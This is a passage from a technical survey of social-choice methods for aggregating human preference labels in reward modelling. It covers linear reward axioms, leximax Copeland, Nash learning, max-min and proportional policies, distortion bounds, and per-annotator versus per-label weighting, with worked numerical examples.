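The results so far assume that each response can have any reward. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response y has a known vector of d features, x_y. Its reward is the weighted sum ⟨θ, x_y⟩, where the vector θ contains one weight per feature. This describes a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation of the text fixed and trains only a final linear layer. Each annotator also has a private weight vector and ranks responses by the weighted sum it gives.

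Requiring the reward to be linear in the features rules out most rankings. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight can put the middle one first or last, so four of the six possible rankings are impossible. In general, d features allow at most m^O(d) of the m! rankings of m responses.

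Even Pareto optimality can fail in this setting. The following example, adapted from a construction by Ge and colleagues, has five annotators, four responses and two features. Three annotators have the weights (1, 3) and two have the weights (−1, 0). Each annotator compares every pair of responses once.

| Response | Features | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
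| P | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.495 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.326 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.002 |

All five annotators prefer S to R, but the linear reward that minimises the logistic loss, with weights of about (0.168, 0.158), ranks S below R.

S would outrank R if the second weight were more than twice the first. But the same two weights must also fit the other five pairs, on which the annotators split 60 to 40 and whose features differ far more. R and S are so close that reversing them barely increases the loss. Each label on that pair adds 0.694, compared with 0.693 for a tie. If S moves ten times as far from R, to (−0.2, 0.1), the fitted reward ranks the two in the right order.

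Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any loss that is convex and never falls as the error grows, if a correct ranking can have a lower loss than a tie. The logistic loss and the other common choices meet these conditions. The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency, since a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Their published proof has a minor error in one annotator's weights, but the weights (1, 3) used above correct it.

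Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of θ. If all annotators agreed, the fit could scale up θ until every pair was clearly separated. When annotators disagree, large reward differences increase the loss because each one contradicts somebody's label, and this keeps θ small. Common pairs and pairs whose options are far apart in feature space then have the most influence on the direction of θ.

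### Leximax Copeland

In the linear model, fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. It does not restore Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority vote sometimes reverses a unanimous preference.

The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight lie at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the ninth lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The ninth beats all the others by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first, because its reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the eight always has a reward equal to that absolute weight. The rule must therefore place some other response above the ninth. For any such response, there are five annotators who produce the same majorities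 and all prefer the ninth to it. The rule still ranks that response above the ninth, because it uses only majority results, which are the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote.

The repair is to give the rule the unanimous preferences as well. Ge and colleagues call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Count how many rivals each response beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
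2. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and require the final ranking to respect all of them.
3. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether any weight vector ranks it first while meeting the requirements. If none does, try the next highest, and so on.
4. Fix that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, until the ranking is complete.
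5. Output a weight vector that produces this ranking.

Each check tries to find a θ such that ⟨θ, x_y − x_z⟩ ≥ 1 for every pair in which y must outrank z. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method needs on the order of m² checks for m responses. In the four-response example, the Copeland scores are 3 for P, 2 for Q, 1 for S and 0 for R. The weights (1, 3) produce that order, so the rule returns P, Q, S, R.

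The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first whenever more than half the annotators do, and keeps a winning response first if an annotator moves it up. It lacks separability, so two groups of annotators may produce the same ranking separately but a different one when combined.

The guarantee depends on each annotator's own ranking being linear in the features. Any annotator's ranking respects all the unanimous preferences, so under this assumption at least one acceptable ranking exists. Without it there may be none, and the rule cannot even choose what to rank first. The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority winners, not each person's complete ranking, and a developer could estimate both from samples.

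### Larger models and balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that rewards more flexible than linear ones can fail in the same way. For polynomials of any fixed degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses and two groups of annotators, one twice the size of the other, for which the best fit breaks both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The two groups disagree about every pair except one, whose responses lie very close together. The other responses constrain the polynomial so tightly that it cannot rank the agreed pair correctly.

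They prove a similar result, but only for Pareto optimality, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy treat a comparison of y and z as an arrow between them in feature space. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, a linear reward fitted with a standard convex loss satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the training data. The only other condition is that at least two annotators have weight vectors that point in different directions.

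This holds because, with such balanced data, an annotator's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that annotator's own weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose θ gave a negative reward to a change that every annotator likes. Turning θ towards that change, while keeping its length the same, would reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. Every annotator's share of the loss would then fall, so θ was not the best fit.

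The equal-length condition is needed because Hollender and Kraiczy also give a case with uniform directions but unequal lengths in which Pareto optimality fails. A developer can equalise lengths by rescaling the feature differences, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Balanced data do not restore pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of annotators have one weight vector and 49% have another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% on every comparison, and to switch completely if 2% of annotators change sides. In many applications, a reward between the two would be more reasonable.

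### The cost of enforcing the axioms

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the features and comparisons as given and measures how far a linear reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. It adds a separate correction ε_y, called slack, to the reward of each response y, which becomes ⟨θ, x_y⟩ + ε_y. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous and majority preference holds by at least a margin η. Where the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one. The corrected reward satisfies all three axioms. The method does not require annotators' rankings to be linear.

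In this program, the total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋ for m responses, which is the amount needed to space the responses η apart using slack alone, without the features. For some datasets, the total slack must be at least half that amount.

Slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed model can use only θ. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the linear part alone fails to meet a required margin. They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial used 500 groups, and therefore 2,000 responses, with 768 features from a fixed language model. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

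| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty on the linear part | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper reports the improvement as a 16.12% reduction, which is the drop in percentage points from 17.51% to 1.39%. In relative terms, the number of reversals fell by 92%. But the researchers counted reversals on the same preferences that the program had used to choose θ. The Bradley-Terry fit minimises a different quantity, so it was bound to look worse by this measure. The figures show that a linear reward could respect nearly all of these preferences, but they are weak evidence of how it would rank new responses.

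### Richer representations and cycles

More features let a reward model represent more rankings, but they can also reveal cycles in the pooled preferences. Dong and colleagues define a reward model's excess loss as its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled shares, and split it into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the representation treats different responses as identical. Agreement cost arises when the remaining shares, such as those in a cycle, fit no single reward. Under mild assumptions, they show that as the representation becomes finer, the lower bound on embedding loss falls and the lower bound on agreement cost rises.

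In one example, two-thirds majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. One representation does not distinguish the first response from the third, while another distinguishes all three. With either representation, the best fit predicts an even split on every pair, so the total excess loss is the same. The finer representation only moves loss from one part of that total to the other.

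More generally, suppose a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, and the final scoring function can take any form. Every reward available with the coarser one is then still available, so the best achievable loss cannot get worse. In experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, however, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of features. The decomposition alone cannot explain that, so limits on the scoring function, the amount of data or the training procedure probably contributed.

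### Counterexamples and large reward models

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. Large reward models differ from the linear model because developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training. The counterexamples also need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction already uses 112 responses to one prompt, in carefully chosen positions. A network that can fit every compared response separately will rank those responses in line with any unanimous preferences. No network can separately fit every response it might have to score, however, so it could still violate unanimous preferences on new text.

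The known Pareto failures also tend to involve nearly identical responses. In the four-response example, R and S are in the wrong order by a reward gap of 0.0018, which changes the odds between them by only about 2% even at β = 0.1. The constructions do not prove that failures are always this small. In the Habermas Machine data, which came from real people's rankings, the linear fit reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences. That fit used fixed features, and how often large, fully trained reward models reverse unanimous preferences remains an open empirical question.

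Unanimity becomes rare as the number of annotators grows, which limits how often Pareto optimality applies to ordinary human feedback. It is more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy propose this approach for methods like Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. A reward model is clearly defective if it prefers a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

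The majority failures are harder to attribute to an overly simple model. They follow from the Borda rule, which the pooled fit implements exactly when the model is flexible enough to score every response separately. Adding capacity therefore does not fix them, and a developer who wants majorities to prevail has to change the labels or the loss. Whether majorities should prevail is a separate question, because the same change overrides the preferences of the two annotators in the running example who rank A last.

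## Rules that aim at average utility, the worst-off group or a mix of answers

Borda scores and majority votes depend only on how annotators order the responses. A developer may care more about how much each response benefits each person. Economists call this benefit utility, and the utilitarian rule picks the response with the highest average utility. This rule assumes that one scale can measure everyone's utility.

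### Same labels, different averages

Both sets of utilities below fit the running example, in which three annotators rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A.

| Response | Case 1: the three | Case 1: the two | Case 1: average | Case 2: the three | Case 2: the two | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
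| C | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

A has the highest average in Case 1, and B does in Case 2. These annotators always choose the response they prefer, so their labels are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels would not show which response has the highest average.

Noise in people's choices reveals a little more about the strength of their preferences if each annotator follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, and so chooses more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. In a uniform population, everyone values A above B by 0.20 and picks A 55% of the time. In a divided population, 60% of people value A above B by 2.20 and pick it 90% of the time, while 40% value B above A by 3.66 and pick A only 2.5% of the time. A's overall win rate is again 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%, but its average utility minus B's is +0.20 in the uniform population and −0.15 in the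 divided one. With one label per annotator, a developer cannot distinguish the two populations.

The cause is the curve of the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues note that if win rates rose in a straight line with utility differences, one could work out average utility from them. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels.

### What repeated labels add

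If each annotator judges the same pair twice, independently, the two answers match 50.5% of the time in the uniform population and 87% of the time in the divided one, so the developer can tell the populations apart. Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical studies in which preferences depend on known features of the responses, as in the linear model of the previous section. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotator types, and a developer could then optimise average welfare or any other welfare measure.

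Two are not enough in general. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, let utilities vary freely between people and tasks. If an annotator picks A over B with probability p, that annotator's utility lead for A is

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If one annotator labels the same pair d times, a developer can estimate the first d terms of this sum without bias. One of the paper's methods does this by giving each annotator a score of H_W − H_{d−W}, where W is the number of times the annotator picked A, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. With d = 2, the scores average +0.15 in both populations above, which wrongly puts A ahead in the divided one. The method needs about 27 labels per annotator to get the order right in that population.

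Aiyer and Shao prove that the required number of repeats grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two alternatives, and that no method can improve on this rate. But a method that randomises how many repeats it uses needs only a constant number per annotator on average. Existing datasets contain far fewer answers per person. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Real people may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong.

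### Average reward as a target

Labels determine only differences in reward, even when each group's labels are known perfectly. Shirali and colleagues therefore ask which ways of combining the groups' rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the labels. They prove that any such method must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) if the combined reward of a response depends only on the groups' rewards for that response. Weighting each group by its share of users gives the average reward, and they argue that any other weights would need a strong justification.

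The result rules out ranking responses by their lowest reward in any group. Suppose group 1's rewards are 3 for A and 1 for B, and group 2's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards makes the lowest 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins, though no labels have changed. With groups of equal size, the average favours A by half a point in both cases. The labels do not supply a common zero, but a developer can still use the lowest reward after fixing one, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy.

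In average utility, a group's weight is proportional to its size, but it doesn't have to depend on how many labels the group gives. Extra labels can simply make the estimate of the group's reward more precise. This requires some record of who gave which label, and Shirali and colleagues study two levels of detail for that record.

At the lower level, the developer knows only which pairs of labels came from the same person, but can still estimate V, the variance across people in how strongly they prefer one response to another. The developer then changes the predicted win rate in direct preference optimisation from σ(h) to approximately σ(h) + ½σ″(h)·V, where h is the average lead that the policy implies and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. This correction brings the result closer to the average-reward policy but does not fully reach it.

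At the higher level, one person of each type labels every pair. The chance that all types prefer y to z is then a product of logistic terms. Dividing it by the chance that they all prefer z leaves exp(g₁ + g₂ + …), where each g is one type's reward lead for y. Unanimous labels therefore give the total lead, and hence the average. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them makes use of those pairs but takes more compute and storage.

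The researchers tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated types of annotator, who each preferred long, short or medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. Policies trained directly on the labels agreed on 67.4% and 71.7%, respectively. The simulation redrew the three types' labels on each pair until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

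The main objection to methods that aim at average utility is that they infer strength of preference from consistency, so a careful annotator with mild views looks the same as a passionate one. A defender can reply that ignoring strength is also a judgement, since it counts a trivial preference as much as an urgent one. A defender can also point to other evidence of strength, such as the time an annotator takes to answer, which Halpern and colleagues mention as a possible signal.

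### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad a method's choice might be when labels cannot identify the best response. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve.

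They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and a personal Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness η, so that an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). (They write β for η.) With one label per annotator and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η))/(1 − exp(−η))

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information. With η = 5, about 2.5% of people give one response, R, a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives R 0 and all others 0.01. The difference in utility between R and any other response is 100 times as large for a supporter of R as for an opponent, but it moves the win rate only about 39 times as far, because the logistic curve flattens out. Every pair of responses therefore splits evenly. R's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response, but a rule using only these labels could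 pick R only by chance.

Nash learning from human feedback, explained below, achieves D(η) exactly. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of D(η)² for the Borda rule and show that the true value is at least about η when η is large. Both bounds therefore also apply to the pooled fit without a KL penalty.

| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Nash learning, worst case | Borda, upper limit |
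|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At η = 5, Nash learning always delivers at least 39% of the best average utility, while the proven guarantee for Borda is 16%. The guarantees get weaker as annotators become more consistent, because annotators who make fewer errors reveal less about how much they care.

The difference grows when training must keep the policy close to a reference policy. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of the pooled fit can rise exponentially with η. In the example that proves this, annotators compare almost everything with one popular response. The fit gets those comparisons right but misorders two responses that appear less often in the data. If the reference policy almost never produces the popular response, training has to choose between the other two and picks the worse one.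 Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy.

These guarantees assume that every annotator gives the same number of labels, so they do not cover data in which a few annotators supply most of the labels. They also describe worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28 even for the group that fared worst.

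### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning skips the reward function and works directly with win rates. Imagine a game between two players who each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response, a randomly chosen annotator picks the better one, and its player wins. Nash learning looks for an equilibrium policy, which solves

max over π, min over π′, of Σ_y Σ_z π(y) · π′(z) · P(y ≻ z)

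Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Its own average utility therefore cannot be far below the highest, which explains the distortion result.

For a single prompt without a KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Fishburn developed in 1984. The lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the five annotators get A whenever w is above one half. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses at random among several responses.

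The 23 voters from the first section have such a cycle, in which X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so X gets 3/11, Y gets 7/11 and Z, the Borda winner, gets only 1/11. Against an opponent who always plays X, this policy loses by 1 when it plays Y and wins by 7 when it plays Z, which averages −7/11 + 7/11 = 0. Its margins against Y and Z also average zero, so no opponent can beat it on average.

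A single reward function cannot express this result, because under strong optimisation the policy concentrates on whichever response has the highest reward. In a symmetrical cycle the rewards are equal, but even a tiny error in them can make one response dominate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed this when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, ordinary RLHF converged on a single colour, while a form of Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time. When the preferences followed the same pattern as the running example, RLHF almost always gave the Borda winner and Nash learning the majority's favourite. The theory therefore held for a trained network, but the test used only one prompt and three one-word answers.

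Group size affects Nash learning mainly by determining which group has a majority. When two groups want different answers, Nash learning always chooses the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. If the developer calculates win rates from pooled labels, label counts matter too, because a prolific annotator can raise a group's share of the labels above half.

This winner-takes-all result is the main objection to Nash learning. In Case 2 above, it picks A, which is worthless to two of the five annotators and has an average utility of 0.60, compared with 0.94 for B. Defenders of Nash learning can answer that no method limited to one anonymous label per person has a better worst-case guarantee. Another defect is that a response can lose probability when it gains support. If one of the four voters who rank the responses X, Z, Y moves Z to the top, Z's margin over X grows from 7 to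 9, but Z's probability falls from 1/11 to 1/13.

### The worst-off group

Max-min methods choose the policy that is best for whichever group does worst under it:

max over π, min over groups g, of E[r_g(y)]

Here r_g is the reward function of group g, and E averages over the policy's responses. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this objective for language models in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that such methods generally require a group label for each evaluator. Without these labels, a developer can cluster annotators by their choices and fit a reward to each cluster.

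In the running example, suppose the three annotators form one group and the other two form another, with their utilities as rewards. In Case 1, the best policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and both groups average 0.84. In Case 2, the best policy gives A 9% of the time and B 91%, and both groups average 0.91.

This calculation doesn't use the share w, so a group's size has no effect. The number of labels affects only how accurately the developer can estimate each group's reward.

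That indifference to group size is also max-min's main weakness. Suppose the two annotators in Case 1 represented 1% of users instead of 40%. Always giving A would yield a utility of 1.0 for the 99% and 0.8 for the 1%. Max-min would still choose the mixture, which lowers utility by 0.16 for the 99% to raise it by 0.04 for the 1%. The result also depends on which groups the developer names and, as shown earlier, on where each group's scale starts. Supporters can reply that averaging does not protect a small group with a great deal to lose, and that a developer can set a minimum group size and measure everyone's gain from a common baseline.

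Brodkey and colleagues measure each group's outcome against the best that a single fixed policy could achieve for that group alone. Their method gives users different mixtures of responses based on their groups, which may overlap. It guarantees every named group a distortion close to D(η), with an error that shrinks as the method collects more labels from that group. In the coffee experiment, the worst group's average distortion fell from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. However, the method no longer trains one policy for everyone, and it requires users' group memberships during both training and use. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than Nash learning's.

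### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want the policy to reflect how opinion is divided. Ideally, it would give each response with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise win rates do not reveal those shares, but they do set a limit, because everyone who ranks y first also prefers it to its toughest rival. The share who rank y first can therefore be no larger than

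u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all rivals z

The method gives each response a probability proportional to u(y). In the running example, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, which match the shares of people who rank them first. For the 23 voters, however, X, Y and Z get probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%, while their first-place shares are 35%, 39% and 26%.

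The table compares this method with the others on the two cases from the start of the section. Each cell lists the answer, its average utility and the utility of the worse-off group.

| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, strongly optimised | B; 0.52; 0.20 | B; 0.94; 0.90 |
| Nash learning | A; 0.92; 0.80 | A; 0.60; 0.00 |
| Proportional | 60% A, 40% B; 0.76; 0.68 | 60% A, 40% B; 0.74; 0.40 |
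| Highest average | A; 0.92; 0.80 | B; 0.94; 0.90 |
| Max-min | 80% A, 20% B; 0.84; 0.84 | 9% A, 91% B; 0.91; 0.91 |

The pooled fit, Nash learning and the proportional method use only win rates, so each must give the same answer in both cases. The proportional method avoids the worst outcome in each case but never reaches the best.

The proportional policy changes gradually with group size, with no sudden switch at one half. When the win rates come from pooled labels, the number of labels each annotator provides has the same effect, because an annotator who labels more counts as a larger share of the population.

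Kim and colleagues also prove that a group making up a share s of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (s + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences. Misreporting can even lower that probability. If the three annotators who favour A falsely rank B below C, u(C) rises from 0 to 0.4 and A's probability drops from 60% to 43%. The same lie makes A win under the Borda rule.

Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which requires giving a Condorcet winner all the probability. The method therefore has an adjustable version that multiplies each u(y) by exp(b·u(y)), where a larger b favours the strongest response more. The researchers tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured how often the policy's choice beat a random film, and the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first-place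 rankings.

At b = 0, the proportional policy won 60% of its contests and its lowest ratio was 0.49. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77%, but their lowest ratio was zero, so some people's favourite film never appeared. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by 0.061 on average under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.001 under the proportional method at b = 1.

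Results from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, were less clear. On questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated evaluators, the proportional method at b = 0 had a lowest ratio of 0.09 and a 62% win rate against the original model, while direct preference optimisation had a lowest ratio of zero and an 86% win rate. On general instructions, the lowest ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the simulated groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise. In these instruction tests, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the outputs, which Kim and colleagues say added noise.

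The strongest reason to reject proportional answers is that some questions have a correct answer. If 40% of annotators mistakenly prefer a false statement, a proportional policy would state it 40% of the time. Developers can avoid this by using the method only where people disagree about values or tastes, but they must then separate those questions from questions of fact. Even on matters of taste, the method counts only people's first choices. In Case 2, it gives A 60% of the time, although the three annotators who prefer A would be nearly as happy with B.

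## Weighting by annotator and weighting by label

Under any voting rule, the win rates depend on how much each annotator counts. If the developer computes them from pooled labels, annotators who give more labels have more influence. The developer can change this by using different weights in the loss, without new labels or a new reward model.

### One loss for both schemes

Suppose n annotators take part and annotator i gives N_i labels, out of N in total. Let L_i(r) be annotator i's mean loss, which is the logistic loss summed over that person's labels and divided by N_i. The developer minimises a weighted sum of these means:

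L(r) = Σ_i α_i · L_i(r)

The weights α_i are positive and add up to one, so α_i is annotator i's share of the total weight.

| Scheme | Annotator's share α_i | Weight of a single label |
|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | N_i/N | 1/N |
| Equal weighting | 1/n | 1/(n · N_i) |

In the first row, N_i cancels, leaving the average loss over all labels, which is the pooled fit. In the second row, every annotator has the same total weight, so each label from a prolific annotator counts for less than a label from an occasional one.

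Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use this form of the loss with a third choice of shares, which makes the pool of annotators resemble a country's population. They explain that minimising the weighted loss amounts to drawing an annotator with probability α_i, drawing one of that person's labels at random, and training on it. They describe the division by N_i as "one person, one voice".

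The Borda result holds for any choice of shares if all annotators compare pairs drawn from the same distribution. P(y ≻ z) is then the weighted share of annotators who prefer y to z, and an unrestricted reward function ranks responses by the Borda scores computed from these shares.

Ordinary training code does not use annotators' identities. It shuffles the labels, takes a batch, and averages the loss over the comparisons in it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), for instance, divides the loss by the number of comparisons. Every label then has the same chance of entering a batch and the same weight within it, so the procedure implements volume weighting, even if the developer never sets a weight or notices the choice. The usual terminology can also obscure this choice. Sana and colleagues call their baseline, with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, "unweighted", which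 is accurate for labels, but the people have unequal weights if they gave different numbers of labels.

To weight annotators equally, a developer can give each label the weight 1/N_i and take a weighted mean within each batch, dividing by the sum of the weights in that batch. Sana and colleagues do this with their own shares in place of equal ones, because the division keeps the training steps comparable in size to those of the ordinary method. However, the division distorts the weights in small batches. With only one label per batch, the weight cancels and training returns to volume weighting. Larger batches reduce the problem, and Sana and colleagues compute the divisor over all the machines working on a batch together. Drawing an annotator first and then one of their labels avoids the division.

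### The same five people with different label counts

In the running example, three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Each annotator's labels are split equally among the three pairs, and only the number of labels per person varies.

| Labels from each of the three | Labels from each of the two | w | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Highest reward | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
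| 200 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.583 | A | 75–25 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.452 | 0.690 | B | 43–57 |
| Any number, equal weighting | Any number, equal weighting | 0.60 | 0.567 | 0.633 | B | 60–40 |

The annotators' preferences are the same across the rows. In the first row, the pooled fit puts A ahead by 0.42 units of reward. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy at β = 0.1 answers A about 98% of the time, whereas under equal weighting it answers B about 95% of the time. In the second row, the weighted majority itself no longer favors A, so fitting to majority labels or using Nash learning would not make A win either, as long as the developer counts labels rather than people.

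A less than twofold difference in the number of labels can change the result. A overtakes B once w exceeds two thirds, which happens when each of the three annotators who favour A gives more than 4/3 as many labels as each of the other two. A single annotator can also change the result. If four of the five give 100 labels each and the fifth, who favours A, gives more than 200, A wins.

These counts matter only where people disagree, but that is a sizeable part of the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. Not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

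### What should be equal

The rule that each annotator counts the same doesn't specify whether they should count the same overall or on each topic. Suppose one annotator gives 5 labels, all on a contested topic such as medical risk, and another gives 100 labels, 5 of them on that topic. Equal weighting gives both annotators the same total weight, divided evenly among their labels. All of the first annotator's weight falls on the contested topic but only a twentieth of the second's does, so the first counts 20 times as much on that topic, although both gave 5 labels there.

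A developer could instead equalise annotators within each topic:

L(r) = Σ_t τ_t · (1/n_t) Σ_i L_it(r)

Here τ_t is the weight of topic t, n_t is the number of people who gave labels on it, and L_it is annotator i's mean loss on that topic. The inner sum runs over those people. The next table shows the ratio of the first annotator's weight to the second's on the contested topic. In the right-hand column, the first annotator gives 50 labels on that topic instead of 5.

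| What the developer equalises | 5 labels against 5 | 50 labels against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1 | 10 |
| Annotators overall | 20 | 20 |
| Annotators within each topic | 1 | 1 |

Giving every annotator the same total weight can do more harm than weighting them by their number of labels. Suppose all five annotators in the running example each give 100 labels on risky questions, and the three who favour A each give another 300 on programming questions. Pooling the labels gives w = 0.6 on the risky questions, the same as if each person had one vote. With equal total weights, the extra programming labels leave only a quarter of each of those three annotators' weight on risky questions, and w there falls to 0.27. B still comes first, but the refusal C now outranks A, which three of the five people like best.

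Equality within topics avoids this but requires two more decisions. The first is how to set τ_t. If the reward model can score each topic independently, this choice doesn't affect the ranking of responses within a topic, which depends only on the relative weights of the people who labelled it. The second decision, where to draw the boundaries between topics, matters more. The formula reduces to equal overall weighting if a single topic covers everything, and to volume weighting if every label is its own topic and all topics count equally. Finer topics have fewer people in each, and most prompts in ordinary preference data have a label from only one person. In practice, a topic therefore has to be something like the set of prompts that the reward model treats as similar, and there is no settled way to identify that set.

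Some common practices give equal weight to units other than people. The InstructGPT team's averaging gave each ranking equal weight, and fitting to majority labels gives each pair equal weight. In HelpSteer2 three to five people judged each pair, so training on every label would give more weight to pairs with more judges. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on every label. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79%, against 67% for the model trained on every label. With both kinds of model, the size of the reward gap separated contested pairs from agreed pairs slightly worse than chance, so it was no use for spotting them. Training on majority labels still gives more influence to people who label more pairs, because they take part in more majorities.

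### The cost in precision

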